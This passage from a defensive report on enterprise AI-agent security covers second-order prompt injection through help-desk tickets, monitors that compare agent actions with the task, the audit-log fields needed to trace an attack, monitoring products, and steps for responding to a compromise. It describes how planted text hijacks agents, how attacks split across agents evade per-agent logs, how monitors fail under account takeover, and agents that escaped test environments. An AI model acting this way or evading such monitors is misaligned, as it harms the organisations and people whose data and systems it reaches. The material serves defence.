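The logs came from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the replay does not account for a blocked agent finding another route. In a small live trial with GPT-5.2, the agent ignored the planted instructions in all 20 runs, so the trial could not show how much protection the check adds for a newer model.

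Other monitors learn how a person usually behaves and flag departures from it. Shavit tested these behavioural profiles against monitors that compare each call with the task, using simulated sessions and setting each method to raise false alarms on 5% of events. The profiles caught 7–12% of the hijacked calls, and the task comparison caught 76%. But the task comparison did no better than chance when an intruder took over the account, because the intruder's requests then defined the task. It would have missed BodySnatcher, in which an attacker impersonating an administrator asked directly for a new account.

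### Why the logs can mislead

An ordinary audit log would list the four steps of the hijacked task as the administrator's own, because the agents act as the user who invoked them. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes the same problem on supercomputers, where an agent can stray from its assigned task while every command it issues remains valid for the user's account. Permission checks and account logs do not record the task, so an investigator can reconstruct it only if the software running the agent saved the request and linked it to each action.

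Separate logs for each agent can miss an attack. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that an audit log may show that agent A has permission to use a tool, but not that A delegated the job to agent B, which used the tool on A's authority. Zenity found that a shared agent's activity tab in Copilot Studio can omit the call altogether. An attack can also be spread across agents so that each agent's log looks normal. In Li's example, one agent writes a file, another reads protected data and a third sends text to an approved model service.

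A log therefore needs at least these fields, all carrying one task number that stays the same along the whole chain:

| Field | Value in the hijacked task | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invoking user and exact request | Administrator, "categorise INC0000002" | What the person wanted |
| Each agent and the agent that called it | Records agent, called by triage agent | Which link the attack used |
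| Account the agent acted under | Administrator's | Whose rights it used |
| Record read | INC0000002, then INC0000001 | Where the instruction may have come from, and what leaked |
| Author of that record | The low-privileged user, for INC0000002 | Who may have planted the text |
| Tool call, with its values and result | `update_ticket`, new description, saved | What changed |

Microsoft advises logging actions, tools and outcomes for incident response. Those logs would show the copy but not who wrote the ticket that prompted it. Reid and colleagues add that each running instance of an agent should have its own identifier, since two instances of the triage agent may be working on different tickets at the same time.

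The log will contain protected text, so it needs the same access limits as the most restricted ticket. It will also contain text planted by attackers, so agents that analyse logs should not have tools that could do harm.

### What the monitoring products do

ServiceNow's AI Control Tower keeps track of a company's agents and models, including some on other vendors' platforms. Its "Agent goal deviation" chart is the closest match to the comparison above. According to ServiceNow's *Security & privacy tab in AI Control Tower* (2025), the software analyses what agents did and uses an AI model to judge whether they departed from their role or objective. ServiceNow warns that the chart may not catch every case. AI Control Tower also has a map of agents and tools that flags access problems, but the map shows the user who ran the agent, so an investigator still has to find out who wrote the injected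 text.

According to ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* (2025, updated through 2026), Zurich Patch 11 lets customers collect traces (records of each step an agent takes) from Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, and adds models and MCP servers to the agent map. It also turns on some security measurements by default, but the notes don't list goal deviation among them, so an administrator should check that it is on.

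The same patch added a kill switch, separate from the one that counts repeated runs on the same records. According to Fortune (2026), ServiceNow describes it as a way to stop any agent in a business with a single action. The release notes list only ServiceNow's own agents, two Amazon agent services and, with limited support, Google's Vertex AI. AI Control Tower can discover agents built in Copilot Studio, but they are not on the list of agents it can stop. A company should therefore note who can switch off each agent on its map, and how.

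ServiceNow's public demonstrations show more about response than detection. In one described by Fortune, a simulated alert reported that an agent contained a hidden instruction to set shipping to $1 and not log the change. The operator then revoked the agent's permissions and traced its actions. Because the alert was simulated, the demonstration could not show whether the product would notice planted text in a ticket. TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'* quotes an analyst who had seen no comparable alerts from competitors, but she was also judging a demonstration.

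AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard on the day it published Costello's research. The company claims that the product prevents prompt injection, blocks data leaks and quarantines malicious users, but the announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate. AppOmni describes a classifier that reviews every prompt before it runs. Like other filters, it may miss attacks that have been reworded. The product's analysis of agents' actions is more relevant to a ticket attack. A buyer should ask whom the product quarantines, because a ticket attack runs in the administrator's session.

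The documentation for MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration product, describes one policy for detecting rogue agents and another for blocking them. MuleSoft can identify an agent by the actor claim in its token. When one agent has called another, that claim names the agent that was called, so the block may stop the records agent while the triage agent that called it keeps reading the ticket.

A buyer can evaluate any of these products by turning it on during the company's own chain test and counting how many hijacked runs and how many clean runs it flags. An automatic response should at first stop only the suspicious task. If it shut down every agent, an attacker could halt the help desk by filing tickets that trigger it.

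### Respond to a compromise

The order matters because agents can go on causing damage while staff investigate.

1. Stop every agent that the planted text could have reached, using the map of calls. If the platform deletes running tasks on shutdown, save their logs first. Switching off the triage agent may not be enough, because agents it started can keep running without a supervisor. Reid and colleagues call these orphaned instances. They recommend that an orchestrator pass its shutdown on to the agents it started, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal fails. Without those features, staff have to find and stop each task with the same task number, cancel scheduled runs and refuse any pending approvals.

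2. Revoke the tokens. Staff should revoke each one separately, because a token obtained by exchange may keep working after the original is cancelled. AI Control Tower can revoke agents' session tokens through Okta, a sign-in service. The company should also end the invoking user's sessions, replace any stored maker credentials the agents used, and remove any roles they assigned.

3. Find and remove the planted text. Otherwise it can work again the next time someone asks an agent about that ticket. The log shows which records the agents read and who wrote them. Staff should then search for the same phrases, and for other text by the same author, in tickets, leads, saved summaries and agents' memories. They should use an ordinary database search, since an agent sent to find the text would have to read it. A copy kept as evidence belongs somewhere no agent can open, and staff should repeat the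 search after restoring a backup.

4. Trace every record the chain touched. This is the same outward search as on the map of agents, but with records: start from the planted ticket and keep adding every record written by a task that read something already on the list. At the invented company, this would add the ticket summary and then the weekly email to managers. The search has to go back to the day the ticket arrived, since agents may have read it many times before anyone noticed. A second list should contain the restricted records those tasks read, with the people who could then see their contents.

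5. Close the link that the attack used. This may mean splitting a team, narrowing a tool or changing what one agent accepts from another. Before switching the agents back on, the company should repeat the chain test on the repaired copy.

### How common the attack is

In October 2026 ServiceNow published a survey, conducted with Phronesis Partners, of more than 3,700 senior security and technology managers in 20 countries. Nine in ten organisations reported an "agentic AI security incident" in the past year, and only 36% of those contained it within 24 hours. Two-thirds could not act automatically when an agent behaved abnormally.

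These figures cannot show how often attackers use one agent to recruit another. The announcement neither defines an incident nor breaks the total down by type, so the nine in ten may include organisations whose agents deleted the wrong file or had too much access by mistake. An organisation with one minor incident counts the same as one with fifty attacks. Respondents came mostly from companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue, and ServiceNow sells the controls that the announcement recommends.

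The well-known incidents that ServiceNow's security chief cited also differ from second-order prompt injection, because the agents were not following text that an outsider had planted in a business record. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* identifies them as cases in which AI companies' own agents escaped test environments and breached outside organisations.

The best-documented cases of one business agent recruiting another, on ServiceNow and in google/adk-python, are still researchers' tests. The lack of reported attacks outside research is weak evidence that none have happened, because an ordinary log would attribute the attack to the administrator, and companies that discover an attack have little reason to announce it. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases mostly capture harm that has already become public, and that real-world data on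 agent failures is still scarce.

A company can get better evidence about itself by running the task comparison on its old logs. It should start with requests with a simple rule, such as categorising a ticket, and look for any that led to a second ticket, a role change or an email.
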